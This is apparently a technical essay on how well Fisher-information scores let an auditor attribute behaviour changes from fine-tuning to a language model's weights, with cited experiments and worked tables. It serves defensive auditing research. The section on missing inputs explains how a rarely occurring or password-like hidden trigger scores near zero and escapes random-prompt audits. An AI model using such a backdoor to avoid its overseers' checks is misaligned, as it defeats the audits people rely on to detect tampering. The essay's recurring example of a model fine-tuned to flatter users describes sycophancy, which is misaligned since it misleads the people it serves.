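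They also found that the average size of the Fisher entries changed by only 0.10% to 0.17% between measurements five steps apart. This is a weak reason to trust F at the base model, because each run had 600 steps, and the changes would compound to between 13% and 23% if they all went the same way. The distribution of Fisher values within layers shifted much more than the average did. The average also can't show whether the sensitive directions have rotated, as some accounts of safety damage suppose.

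### Measured errors

Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning*, measured the quadratic approximation's error on real training updates. They trained a small network on five rotated versions of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one after another, and used a second-order Taylor expansion to predict how much the loss on earlier versions would rise. At a low learning rate, the updates had an average length of 1.23, the loss rose by 0.30 on average, and the prediction was off by 0.15. At a high learning rate, the average length was 8.19, the rise was 2.26 and the error was 1.55. The error was therefore half the rise even for the short updates, and about two-thirds of it for the long ones. Their expansion used the gradient and Hessian of the loss instead of F, so the experiment tests a close relative of the Fisher score.

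In language models, most of the evidence comes from adding random noise. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports the KL divergence after adding noise to the activations in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. At a noise level of 0.5, the median was 0.099 nats. Quadratic growth from there would give 0.40 at level 1, 1.6 at level 2 and 9.9 at level 5. The measured values were 0.54, 2.0 and 3.8, so the quadratic estimate was too low at levels 1 and 2 and much too high at level 5. The paper attributes the slower growth at high noise to outputs approaching a uniform distribution.

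To find out how much precision each weight matrix needs, Orr, Ribar and Luschi (2025), in *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation*, added random noise to the weights and predicted the KL divergence from each matrix's average diagonal Fisher entry. Allocating precision this way strongly improved 8 of 11 models. The exceptions were the Gemma models, for which the predicted divergence was also wrong. Dropping the cross terms probably doesn't explain the error, since they average to zero for independent noise. The remaining explanations are higher-order effects, a bad estimate of the Fisher information, or chance variation if a few eigenvalues dominate. The successes are less reassuring for an auditor, because a real update is not independent noise and its cross terms may not average to zero.

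In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared possible predictors of forgetting. They trained a small network on digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it only on the digits, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The true KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. A Fisher-weighted length of the update explained 58%, no more than the spectral norm, which doesn't use Fisher information. The comparison is not a clean test of the quadratic approximation, because they computed F on inputs from the old task and the KL divergence on inputs from the new one.

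The exact KL divergence is also an incomplete measure of damage. In one set of language-model experiments, it explained 71% of the variance in damage. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which estimated the divergence from 100 examples, found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and lost performance on other tasks, equivalent to about 27% of the variance.

Large-step error is the easiest of the failures to detect, because an auditor with both models can compute the true KL divergence from their output probabilities and compare it with the score. It helps to repeat the comparison for fractions of the update:

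| Fraction of the drop of 6 | Fisher score | True KL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0022 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.145 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 1.55 | 8.7 |

A ratio near 1 throughout means the quadratic approximation works for the total divergence on these prompts. If the ratio drifts, the layer shares are suspect too, because we can't tell from the score which layers the missing nats belong to. Comparing the scores at the two ends is a weaker check. For example, if the logit goes from −3 to 3, F is the same at both ends and both scores are 0.81 nats, but the true divergence is 2.7 nats.

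### Missing inputs

As the hidden-trigger example showed, a weight change scores zero if no sampled prompt brings out its effect. Including the trigger at its natural frequency hardly helps. If it occurs in one prompt in 10,000 and moves the output there by 5 nats, the average over all prompts is 0.0005 nats. A harmless change in style that moves every output by 0.01 nats would score 20 times higher.

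With 1,000 random prompts, there is a 90% chance that none contains this trigger. It takes about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. If an auditor can recognise the triggered behaviour and doesn't see it in n random prompts, then with 95% confidence its frequency is below about 3/n. If the trigger is a password that no ordinary user would type, its frequency in ordinary text is effectively zero, and no random sample will be large enough.

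The same problem can arise without deliberate triggers. Springer and colleagues show that, if the base model is already optimal for a skill, how much of that skill is lost equals the KL divergence averaged over prompts for that skill, which may be very different from the fine-tuning data. A low score on mathematics problems is therefore weak evidence that refusals are unchanged.

Each token a language model writes becomes part of the context for the next, so an auditor who uses only text from the base model can miss contexts that the fine-tuned model produces. Entesari and colleagues bound the resulting error in F for steering vectors. Their bound grows with the total size of the interventions at all earlier positions, so it allows larger errors in long responses.

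*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* measures how much F depends on the choice of text by comparing the 128 leading Fisher directions for GPT-2 Small's activations on 1,000 Wikipedia passages with those on 300 passages of code. Principal angles measure the overlap between the two sets, from 0° for a shared direction to 90° for no overlap. The angles averaged 56° and ranged from 5° to nearly 90°. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, because 300 passages are few for estimating 128 directions. Comparing two halves of the Wikipedia passages would show how much.

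Nobody appears to have tested Fisher scores on a language model with a planted trigger. An auditor can at least record the KL divergence for each prompt and look at the largest values instead of the average, since a 5-nat outlier is obvious among thousands of prompts near 0.01. Scoring each source of prompts separately, and including text generated by the fine-tuned model, would reveal changes confined to one kind of input. These checks can't find a trigger that is absent from every source, because that requires a separate search for triggers.

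### Too few gradients

Even with the right prompts, the estimate of F may have too low a rank for some uses. Each outer product ggᵀ has rank 1, so an estimate from n examples, with one gradient each, has rank at most n. For a model with 7 billion weights and 10,000 gradients, the estimate assigns a curvature of exactly zero to at least 99.9998% of the dimensions. Averaging over all possible outputs, instead of sampling one, raises the limit to n(V − 1), where V is the vocabulary size, but takes more computation.

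A two-weight example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) half of the time and (1, −1) the other half. The true F is then the identity matrix, which means that every direction is equally sensitive. An auditor who draws only the first gradient gets

F̂ = [[1, 1], [1, 1]]

with eigenvalues 2 and 0. The update (1, −1) scores zero instead of the correct 1. Had the auditor drawn the other gradient, the score would have been 2. The average over the two is right, and the same holds in general: for a fixed update, the total score is an average of n numbers ½(gᵀΔ)², and its accuracy doesn't depend on the number of weights as such. The eigenvectors are much less reliable. If a million directions were equally sensitive, 1,000 gradients would give at most 1,000 nonzero eigenvalues, averaging 1,000 times the true value, and all the rest would be zero. The model would seem to have a small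 "sensitive subspace" that didn't exist.

Undersampling also distorts the alignment ratio, because the ratio uses a matrix inverse. For a behaviour with gradient (1, 0) and the update (1, −0.9), the ratio is 0.55 with the true F but 400 with F̂. The correct matrix can't give a ratio above 1, so a value that high clearly indicates undersampling. Even if the prompts for F include the behaviour's own, one sampled output per prompt may be too few to prevent it.

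The number of examples an auditor needs depends on the question. *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models* (2024) reports that 1–5% of the training data is enough for reliable Fisher estimates in BERT, an older language model. But that comparison covered only the parameters with the highest Fisher values, at most the top 5%, so it provides little evidence about weak directions or eigenvectors. An auditor can test the leading eigenvectors by splitting the gradients into two halves, finding the eigenvectors with one half, and measuring their curvature with the other. If the curvature is much lower on the second half, the eigenvectors mostly fit noise.

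Real networks have many directions of very low curvature, so not every near-zero eigenvalue is an artefact of sampling. Small effects along these directions can add up. An update with a coefficient of 1 along each of a million directions with eigenvalue 0.000001 scores 0.5 nats, the same as an update with a coefficient of 1 along one direction with eigenvalue 1.

Lanzillotta and colleagues tested the effect of avoiding only the steepest directions by removing from each training step its component along the 20 leading Hessian eigenvectors of each earlier task. On a sequence of 20 image-classification tasks, this reduced the average loss of accuracy from 0.29 to 0.16 in one network and from 0.25 to 0.11 in another. Roughly half of the forgetting remained, though the results varied a lot between runs. The remaining forgetting may have come from the many weaker directions, or from steps so large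 that the original eigenvectors no longer described the curvature.

### Singular models

More data cannot make F invertible if the model has parameter directions along which its outputs don't change to first order. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies such models. Ordinary statistical theory assumes that every small change in the parameters changes the distribution, and that the KL divergence is shaped like a bowl around the starting point. In a singular model, it can be shaped like a valley, several crossing valleys, or a bowl with an extremely flat bottom.

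In a yes/no model whose logit is the product ab of two weights, the Fisher matrix is zero when both weights are zero, which gives p = 0.5. The quadratic approximation therefore gives zero divergence for any change from that point. This is correct if only a changes, since the logit stays at zero however far a moves. But changing both weights to 1 raises the logit to 1 and produces a KL divergence of 0.12 nats. For small equal changes of size t, the divergence is about t⁴/8, a fourth-order effect that a quadratic formula cannot represent.

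The theory measures this flatness by the fraction of nearby weight settings that keep the KL divergence below some small ε. In a regular model with d weights, this fraction shrinks like ε^(d/2). In a singular model the exponent can be much smaller. For example, if a and b each range from −1 to 1, about 13% of the settings in the product model are within 0.0001 nats of the starting point, compared with about 0.13% if each weight instead set the logit for its own half of the prompts. The number of weights, or even the number of nonzero eigenvalues of F, can therefore be a poor guide to how tightly the outputs constrain a model.

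LoRA has the same product structure. Training usually starts with one of the two thin matrices at zero, so the Fisher entries for the other matrix are all zero at first. In the small model, let a start at 1 and b at 0, and let fine-tuning raise both by 1. The logit goes from 0 to 2, and the true divergence is 0.43 nats. Scoring the two factors gives 0.125, because it leaves out the effect of changing them together. Scoring the product gives 0.5. The earlier rule that the total score is the same in every coordinate system applies to small updates, and this one is not small. An auditor should therefore score Δ, the product of the LoRA matrices, instead of the factors.

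Singularity also affects influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a training example had more or less weight. The classical formula uses the inverse Hessian, so it is ill-defined for singular models, as Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, although damping is a common remedy. Their alternative takes many noisy training steps from the trained weights, with a penalty that keeps the weights nearby, and estimates influence from how the losses on different examples vary together across the sampled weights. In regular models, the leading term of this estimate is the classical influence function. In singular models, the estimate can also include higher-order effects. Sampling introduces a new source of error, because the usual convergence guarantees may not hold and there is no rigorous rule for choosing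 the size of the neighbourhood.

For a single update, an auditor can check for singular behaviour without sampling. The auditor moves the weights along a direction with a Fisher score of zero and measures the true KL divergence at several distances on the same prompts. If the divergence stays at zero, the direction is flat over that range. If doubling a small distance multiplies the divergence by about 16 instead of 4, the effect is fourth-order and the Fisher score does not capture it.

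## What do elastic weight consolidation scores say about a change?

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) has a longer experimental record than most methods that score individual weights with Fisher information. Researchers use it in continual learning, where a model learns a series of tasks without revisiting the earlier data. Ordinary training on a new task tends to ruin performance on the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. EWC reduces the damage by penalizing changes to the weights to which the old tasks are most sensitive.

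### The penalty and its two justifications

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, added a quadratic penalty to the loss on the new task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θ* is the vector of weights after training on the old tasks, Fᵢᵢ is the diagonal Fisher entry at θ* on the old data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If θ* is the base model's weights and θ is the fine-tuned model's, then θᵢ − θᵢ* is Δᵢ. With λ = 1, the penalty is the diagonal version of the Fisher score, ½ΣFᵢᵢΔᵢ².

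One justification for EWC is that the brain seems to preserve a skill by making the synapses behind it harder to change, and EWC does something similar to weights. A large network has many weight settings that perform a task equally well, so there is probably a solution to the new task close to the old weights. Training can look for it by moving the weights that matter least to the old task.

The other justification is Bayesian. What the old data revealed about the weights becomes the prior for the new task:

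log p(θ | old, new) = log p(new | θ) + log p(θ | old) − log p(new)

The middle term contains all the information to be retained, but nobody can compute it for a real network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced it with a Gaussian centred on θ*, whose precision (inverse variance) for each weight comes from Fᵢᵢ. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, which gives the penalty. In theory, this also fixes λ, because the precision should grow in proportion to the number of old examples, but in practice researchers choose λ by trial and error. An auditor doesn't need to justify the Gaussian or the choice of λ, since expanding the KL divergence leads to the same formula.

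In the original experiments, a network learned to classify several versions of the MNIST digits, each with its pixels shuffled differently. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier versions. Penalizing changes to every weight equally kept the network from forgetting the first version but left it too little freedom to learn the second, while EWC allowed it to do both. In a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) again found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting, though it slightly impaired learning of new tasks.

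### From sensitivity to attribution

Fᵢᵢ measures how sensitive the old behaviour is to weight i. It contains no information about whether fine-tuning moved that weight, or about what the move did. Consider three weights:

| Weight | Fᵢᵢ | Δᵢ | ½FᵢᵢΔᵢ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 |
| C | 1 | 0.3 | 0.045 |

Ranking by Fᵢᵢ puts A first, although A did not change and so had no effect. Ranking by the size of the change puts B first. Only ranking by the product, FᵢᵢΔᵢ², puts C first, and C accounts for most of the diagonal score. EWC importances therefore show where a change would matter, but an auditor has to multiply them by Δᵢ² to find which parts of the actual change had the most effect.

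The same form of score appears in network pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller. Setting a weight θᵢ to zero changes it by −θᵢ, so the estimated increase in loss is ½Fᵢᵢθᵢ².

The product still omits the cross terms between weights, and it doesn't show the direction of the change. It also depends on the prompts used to compute F. EWC computes F on old tasks, so a large share of the score means the change probably damaged existing skills. For the auditor of the flattering model, that damage would be a side effect.

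The scores need more careful interpretation if the model was trained with EWC. Once training has converged, the gradients of the new loss and the penalty cancel at every weight, so Δᵢ = −gᵢ/(λFᵢᵢ), where gᵢ is the gradient of the new loss. Substituting this into the score gives gᵢ²/(2λ²Fᵢᵢ). A weight with a hundredth of another's Fisher value and the same gᵢ therefore has 100 times the score. The highest scores may then belong to weights that an importance map marks as unimportant, because EWC directed more of the change to them.

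### Five ways of computing the diagonal

The original EWC paper does not specify how to compute Fᵢᵢ, and its authors released no code. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five methods that researchers have used since. All of them average squared gradients of log-probabilities:

- **Exact** takes the gradient for every possible class and weights its square by the model's probability for that class.
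- **Exact on a subset** does the same for 500 randomly chosen examples.
- **Sampled labels** draws one class per example from the model's probabilities and squares only that gradient.
- **Empirical** squares the gradient for the dataset's label, which gives the diagonal of the empirical Fisher.
- **Batched** adds up the gradients for the dataset's labels over a batch of 128 examples and squares the sum.

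He tested them on Split CIFAR-10, in which a network learns to classify ten kinds of small photograph, two kinds at a time. The table gives the mean final accuracy over 30 random seeds, with standard errors, for the best λ he found for each method.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 |
| Sampled labels | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 |
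| Empirical | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 |
| Batched | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 |

Van de Ven concludes that computing the Fisher exactly is substantially better, and he recommends using fewer examples rather than taking other shortcuts. The evidence for a difference is weaker than his conclusion suggests, because the exact Fisher beats the empirical Fisher by 1.63 points, or about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are independent. All five methods improve on no penalty by far more than that, and the worst achieves 89% of the best one's gain. On the easier Split MNIST, all five reached about 99%, compared with 85% without a penalty.

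His recommendation is also hard to apply to a language model, where the "classes" are the tokens of the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, the exact method takes 100,000 gradients for each position in a text, so sampling tokens from the model is the practical choice.

The best λ differs much more across the five methods. On Split MNIST, it was orders of magnitude larger for the batched method than for the exact one. The popular libraries Avalanche and PyCIL use the batched method, so it is probably the most common in published work. A λ copied from another paper can therefore be far too large or too small. *Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of EWC and similar methods on brain recordings, repeats van de Ven's complaint that most papers don't explain how they computed the Fisher information.

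### Squaring before or after adding

The batched method exists because PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, normally returns one combined gradient per batch. For two examples with gradients g₁ and g₂ for some weight,

(g₁ + g₂)² = g₁² + g₂² + 2g₁g₂

If two gradients are 1 and −1, the sum of their squares is 2 but the square of their sum is 0. If both are 1, the results are 2 and 4. When the labels are drawn independently from the model itself, each gradient averages zero, so the product of the two gradients, which accounts for the difference, also averages zero. Squaring the sum is then a valid way to estimate the Fisher diagonal. With the dataset's labels, the product may not average zero.

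Suppose a weight's gradient has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across examples. The average square of the individual gradients is 1.01. Summing the gradients over a batch of 128 examples, squaring the sum and dividing by 128 gives 1 + 128 × 0.01 = 2.28 on average. If the mean were zero, both methods would give 1. The batched method therefore inflates the importance of weights that the examples push slightly but consistently in one direction, and in this case more than doubles it. An auditor can't correct this with a different λ, because the error varies from weight to weight. Most code also averages the loss over the batch instead of summing it, which divides every entry by another 128. A larger λ does correct this second error, which helps to explain the very different penalty strengths.

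### Confident predictions

EWC computes importance at the end of training on a task, when the network may already be confident in its correct answers. Liu and Chang blame EWC's poor record on the resulting near-zero importances, and they flip the sign of every logit to restore them. In one test, a network learned 50 classes of photographs, then 50 more in five groups of ten. Final accuracy over all 100 classes was 11.44% with EWC and 66.18% with flipped logits. In another test, a pretrained vision-and-language model learned four tasks in turn. With EWC, the model ended up losing 90.66% of its gain on the second task, which tested reasoning about pairs of photographs. Flipping the logits reduced this to 27.48% and barely changed how well the model learned each new task.

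Some of this improvement may come from a weak baseline. Liu and Chang built their image experiments on PyCIL, so their plain EWC may have used batched gradients, which need a much larger λ. In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), the EWC penalty was only about a ten-thousandth of the data loss with importances computed after convergence, so the authors computed them at epoch 10 instead. But their formula also squares mini-batch gradients and has no λ, so convergence may not be the only reason the penalty was small. If every importance had shrunk by the same factor, a λ of 10,000 would have been enough to correct it.

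The empirical Fisher distorts attribution because it shrinks some examples' contributions much more than others'. An example that the model gets right with 99.9% confidence adds almost nothing, while one it gets wrong adds a great deal. The attribution shares therefore mostly reflect the weights involved in the model's mistakes.

### EWC as a constraint

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, starts from a different question: what should training on a new task leave unchanged? Suppose the answer is the loss on every old example. Let gₙ be the gradient of the loss on example n. To first order, an update changes that loss by gₙᵀΔ, and the average squared change is

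(1/N) Σₙ (gₙᵀΔ)² = Δᵀ [ (1/N) Σₙ gₙgₙᵀ ] Δ

The matrix in brackets is the empirical Fisher. To first order, the expression is the mean squared change in loss on the labelled examples, whether or not the matrix approximates curvature or a KL divergence. A value of 0.04, for example, means a root-mean-square change of 0.2 nats. An auditor who has only an empirical Fisher can report that figure, as long as the report doesn't present it as a divergence between models.

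The derivation also shows why examples the model fits well contribute so little. Each term includes the squared length of the loss gradient at the output, which is small for these examples. For a classifier, this gradient is p − y, where p holds the predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Wiest divides by the squared length plus a small damping term, so that examples count roughly equally however well the model fits them. Because of the damping term, an example the model fits perfectly still contributes nothing.

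He tested the effect of wrong labels by training a small network on 512 points with 5% of the labels flipped. The flipped examples supplied 78% of the trace of the empirical Fisher (the sum of its diagonal), but only 5% after the normalisation. If an auditor uses a dataset's labels, a few annotation errors could largely determine the ranking of weights. Drawing outputs from the model instead keeps wrong labels out of the calculation, unless the model has learned them.

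Using the scores as a penalty produced modest gains. Wiest fine-tuned an image classifier on ten groups of classes in sequence, chose each penalty strength λ on validation data, and measured the final accuracy on held-out images. He did the same with the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three text tasks.

| Method | Images (%) | Text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 28.1 | 57.0 |
| EWC, empirical Fisher | 64.2 | 57.0 |
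| EWC, sampled labels | 64.8 | 57.6 |
| EWC, normalised | 66.2 | 56.9 |
| Training on all tasks together | 82.0 | 63.9 |

The normalised version beat ordinary EWC on images by 2.00 points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). On text, no version clearly beat training without a penalty. EWC's record with image classifiers may therefore not carry over to language models, although the text experiment had less forgetting to prevent.

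In a separate comparison, Wiest tuned λ for each method on the same results he reported. Liu and Chang's remedy, flipping the logits, did worse than plain EWC on images (56.9% against 59.8%), equally well on text, and much better at image segmentation. So it helps in some settings but is not a general correction to the importances.

### Fisher estimates from the optimiser

Computing the diagonal takes extra gradients, but the Adam optimiser already produces something similar during training. It keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient and uses it to set the size of that weight's steps. In *Fishers for Free*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) used v in place of the empirical Fisher diagonal in six settings, including EWC, pruning and model merging, and found similar performance overall.

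On Split CIFAR-100, EWC reached 75.96% accuracy with the empirical Fisher and 75.30% with v. The v result required multiplying v by the number of examples used for the Fisher estimate, because v is computed by squaring a batch average. Without that correction, accuracy fell to 61.53%. The Fisher calculation for the EWC experiments took about 1,250 seconds, while loading and rescaling v took less than one second.

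The auditor's main difficulty is that v describes the training data, and nobody can recompute it for prompts about bad arguments or any other behaviour the auditor chooses. It also mixes gradients from different points in training, mostly from the last thousand or so steps at Adam's default setting. Li and colleagues note that developers do not usually release their optimisers' internal state.

Using v from the fine-tuning run itself creates a further problem. Adam moves each weight by −ηmᵢ/√vᵢ, where η is the learning rate and mᵢ is a running average of the gradient, so for a single step vᵢΔᵢ² = η²mᵢ². Multiplying by vᵢ cancels Adam's scaling and leaves a score proportional to the squared average gradient. This score measures how hard the fine-tuning data pushed on each weight, which may have little to do with how moving that weight affected any particular behaviour.

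### A good penalty from a poor attribution

Inaccurate importance scores can still make good penalties, as Benzing (2020) shows in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, so the success of EWC is not strong evidence for Fisher-based attribution. Benzing studied Synaptic Intelligence, a rival to EWC whose importance scores start as an attribution of the fall in loss to individual weights. At each training step, the method multiplies each weight's gradient by the change in that weight. Summed over all weights and steps, these products should equal the total fall in the loss.

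In practice, the method uses the same batch of examples for the gradient and for the movement. If the true gradient is g and the batch adds noise σ, the product in plain gradient descent is proportional to (g + σ)², which averages g² + σ² instead of g². The noise part turned out to be five to six times larger than the real attribution. Benzing separated the two and used each as a penalty on a sequence of image-classification tasks:

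| Importance score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | 74.4 |
| Noise part only | 75.1 |
| Corrected attribution | 72.5 |
| Diagonal Fisher (EWC) | 73.1 |
| Square root of diagonal Fisher | 73.5 |

The noise alone protected old tasks slightly better than the full method, and the corrected attribution did worst. Benzing explains that the noise part is nearly proportional to the square root of the Fisher diagonal, so it measures sensitivity. This supports using Fisher information to choose which weights to protect. It also shows that the best score for that purpose can be a poor measure of which weights contributed to learning.

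In the last two rows, F and √F protect about equally well against forgetting, but they can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Suppose two weights with Fisher values of 1 and 0.0001 moved by 1 and 30. Weighting their squared changes by F gives 1 and 0.09, while weighting them by √F gives 1 and 9. An auditor could not use results on forgetting to decide which ranking is right.

A penalty can work despite such errors. If it wrongly protects a million weights, the network can usually learn the new task with others, and tuning λ corrects any error in overall scale. But an audit uses the scores to decide which weights to examine, so each wrongly ranked weight is a false lead.

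This tolerance has limits. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, trained image generators on a sequence of classes and had them rehearse images from an earlier copy of the model. On CIFAR-10, rehearsal alone gave an average error score of 61.2. Adding EWC with the diagonal Fisher raised the error to 72.6, while a version that kept only the direction of the average gradient lowered it to 50.5. They report only one penalty strength, so poor tuning may explain part of the diagonal version's poor result.

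Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the scores more directly. They trained an agent to play the video game Breakout and then added random noise to its weights. Noise that was larger where the diagonal Fisher was low did less harm than uniform noise, so the diagonal does contain information about sensitivity. They then confined the noise to changes that, according to the Fisher estimate, should have no effect on the output. This did as much harm as the noise that was larger where the diagonal was low. In their words, the method was "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant". An auditor who dismisses a weight as unimportant because its Fisher value is near zero could be making the same mistake.

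## Do edits confirm what Fisher scores point to?

Kirkpatrick and colleagues changed their agent's weights, measured how well it played, and found that their Fisher estimate was over-confident. An auditor needs to run the same kind of intervention test, because a Fisher score only predicts how much a weight change matters, and even a correct score doesn't show which behaviour changed.

### Four tests

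Researchers intervene in four ways. They train only the selected weights, freeze them and train the rest, restore the selected weights to their base values, or remove them, usually by setting them to zero. These tests can give conflicting results even in a tiny model.

Let the logit of yes be the sum of two weights. In the base model, weight 1 is 3 and weight 2 is −4, so the probability of yes is 27%. Fine-tuning raises weight 1 to 5 and leaves weight 2 alone, and the probability rises to 73%. The table gives the probability of yes after each test:

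| Test | Applied to weight 1 | Applied to weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Train only this weight | 73% | 73% |
| Freeze this weight, train the other | 73% | 73% |
| Restore this weight to its base value | 27% | 73% |
| Set this weight to zero | 2% | 99% |

Fine-tuning changed only weight 1, but restoring each weight to its value before fine-tuning is the only edit that shows this. Either weight can raise the logit by 2, so training either one alone produces the whole behaviour, and freezing one moves the change to the other. Setting weight 1 to zero removes the 3 it had before fine-tuning as well as the 2 that fine-tuning added. The diagonal Fisher is the same for both weights, so it doesn't distinguish them either, unless the auditor multiplies it by the squared change in each weight, Δᵢ².

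Restoration also has problems when weights interact. In the earlier LoRA example, fine-tuning raised a from 1 to 2 and b from 0 to 1, so the logit ab rose from 0 to 2. Restoring only a lowers the logit by 1, and restoring only b lowers it by 2. These effects sum to 3, which is more than the total change of 2. If the auditor instead applies each change alone to the base model, changing a has no effect on the logit and changing b raises it by 1. Running the test in both directions reveals the interaction.

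A behaviour can also disappear because the edit broke the model. If restoring a layer stops the flattery but also makes the answers incoherent, the auditor has learned little about flattery. The auditor therefore needs to test the model's other abilities and compare the result with the same edit on randomly chosen weights. For restoration, the random weights should have changed about as much in total during fine-tuning as the selected ones, because undoing a bigger change usually has a bigger effect.

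### Training only the selected weights

Most of the experiments train only the selected weights, because they are meant to make fine-tuning more efficient or less damaging. In *On Surgical Fine-tuning for Language Encoders*, Lodha, Belapurkar and colleagues (2023) scored each layer of BERT by combining its diagonal Fisher entries on 100 examples of a task, then trained only the one to five highest-scoring layers. On most of 15 language tasks, this came within about five percentage points of training the whole model. They concluded that task-specific information is often located in a few layers.

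The results include no random selection for comparison, but they do include a "Bottom 1" layer, apparently the one with the lowest score. Trained alone, it did worse than the highest-scoring layer on seven tasks, better on five and equally well on three. On four tasks it did slightly better than the five highest-scoring layers together. The score has some use, since on a test of grammatical judgement the top layer reached 0.42 and the bottom one 0.21. But good performance from a few layers is weak evidence that the task belongs there if the supposedly least relevant layer can often learn it too.

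Lodha and colleagues also found that the ranking of layers hardly changed over ten epochs of training. This stability helps when choosing layers in advance, but it also means an auditor can learn almost nothing from the ranking about what fine-tuning changed.

The FISH Mask, which Sung, Nair and Raffel introduced in 2021, selects individual weights to train. It computes the diagonal Fisher on a sample of task data, keeps the weights with the largest entries, and blocks the gradient to all others. Rostami and colleagues tested it on detecting cracks in images. With SAM2-Tiny, a Fisher mask of 0.19 million weights achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 57.0%. Random selection achieved 48.3% with 0.3 million weights and needed 6.95 million to reach 57.6%. Fisher selection clearly did better here, although random selection can be erratic. In one of their other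 comparisons, its F1 score had a standard deviation of 18.6 points across three seeds.

In language models the advantage is smaller. Xue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FISH-Tuning*, applied the mask to the weights that LoRA adds, using the empirical Fisher. Their candidates were the LoRA weights in the first five layers of BERT. They selected as many of these as one, two, three or four whole layers contain, and compared the highest Fisher values with a random selection and with the lowest values. The scores are averages over six tasks:

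| Weights trained | Ordinary LoRA in the first layers | Highest Fisher | Random | Lowest Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer's worth | 68.45 | 68.90 | 68.74 | 66.71 |
| 2 layers' worth | 70.42 | 72.25 | 69.62 | 67.93 |
| 3 layers' worth | 72.08 | 72.64 | 71.89 | 71.86 |
| 4 layers' worth | 72.11 | 72.91 | 72.92 | 72.65 |

Xue and colleagues write that random and reversed selection "consistently fail to match" the Fisher mask. The table supports this for reversed selection, but the Fisher mask's lead over random selection at the four sizes is 0.16, 2.63, 0.75 and −0.01 points, and only the second is large. Some convergence is unavoidable in the last row, because any two selections of four-fifths of the candidates share at least three-quarters of their weights.

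The random baseline also changes the meaning of the layer experiment by Pang and colleagues, whose selective LoRA preserved much more commonsense ability than ordinary LoRA after training on mathematics. They ran a version with the same number of layers chosen at random. These are the commonsense averages:

| Model | LoRA in all layers | Random layers | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8 | 27.1 | 31.8 |
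| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.8 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.4 | 29.1 | 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.0 | 38.5 | 46.2 |

In Llama-3.2-3B, where selection seemed to help most, training randomly chosen layers produced 12.9 of the 14.3 points gained, so most of the benefit came from training fewer layers, whichever they were. In the other three models, random layers produced only 16% to 39% of the gain, so the choice of layers does seem to matter there. It matters less for learning the mathematics, where the selected layers beat random ones by 0.5 to 1.6 points. This is only indirect evidence for Fisher scores, because the researchers chose the layers using a proxy.

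Pang and colleagues also combined LoRA with elastic weight consolidation, which put a Fisher penalty on every layer. In three models, this preserved about as much commonsense ability as leaving some layers out at random (within 1.4 points). In Llama-3.2-3B, it preserved 5.8 points less.

### Freezing the sensitive weights

Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning*, reversed the FISH Mask by freezing the weights with high Fisher values and training only those with the lowest. They did this for task arithmetic, which treats Δ as a vector that can be added to a model to give it a skill or subtracted to remove the skill. An update should combine well with others if it barely affects the outputs on other tasks, so weights with low Fisher values are a natural place for it. They report better results than existing methods at both adding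 and subtracting tasks.

Fine-tuning can therefore teach a task through the most sensitive weights or through the least sensitive ones. The least sensitive weights can do this because their small effects add up and they can change more. If an auditor froze the high-Fisher weights, repeated the fine-tuning and still got a model that flatters users, this would show that flattery can be learned through other weights, but not which weights the original training used.

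Rostami and colleagues compared several signals for deciding which groups of weights to freeze during training, using eight image-classification tasks:

| Groups that stay trainable | Accuracy (%) | Average weights trained (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.8 | 4.0 |
| Largest gradients | 70.7 | 8.1 |
| Largest Fisher values | 76.0 | 11.6 |
| Largest weight updates | 77.8 | 5.6 |
| Largest shifts in the distribution of Fisher values | 82.7 | 7.0 |

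Using the size of the weight updates, which takes no Fisher calculation, worked slightly better than using the size of the Fisher values and required half as many trainable weights. The comparison is uneven, though, because the rule based on Fisher values left nearly all of the 22 million weights trainable on four of the tasks and fewer than 2 million on the other four. The signals tried did not include the product FᵢᵢΔᵢ², the one an auditor would most like to see tested.

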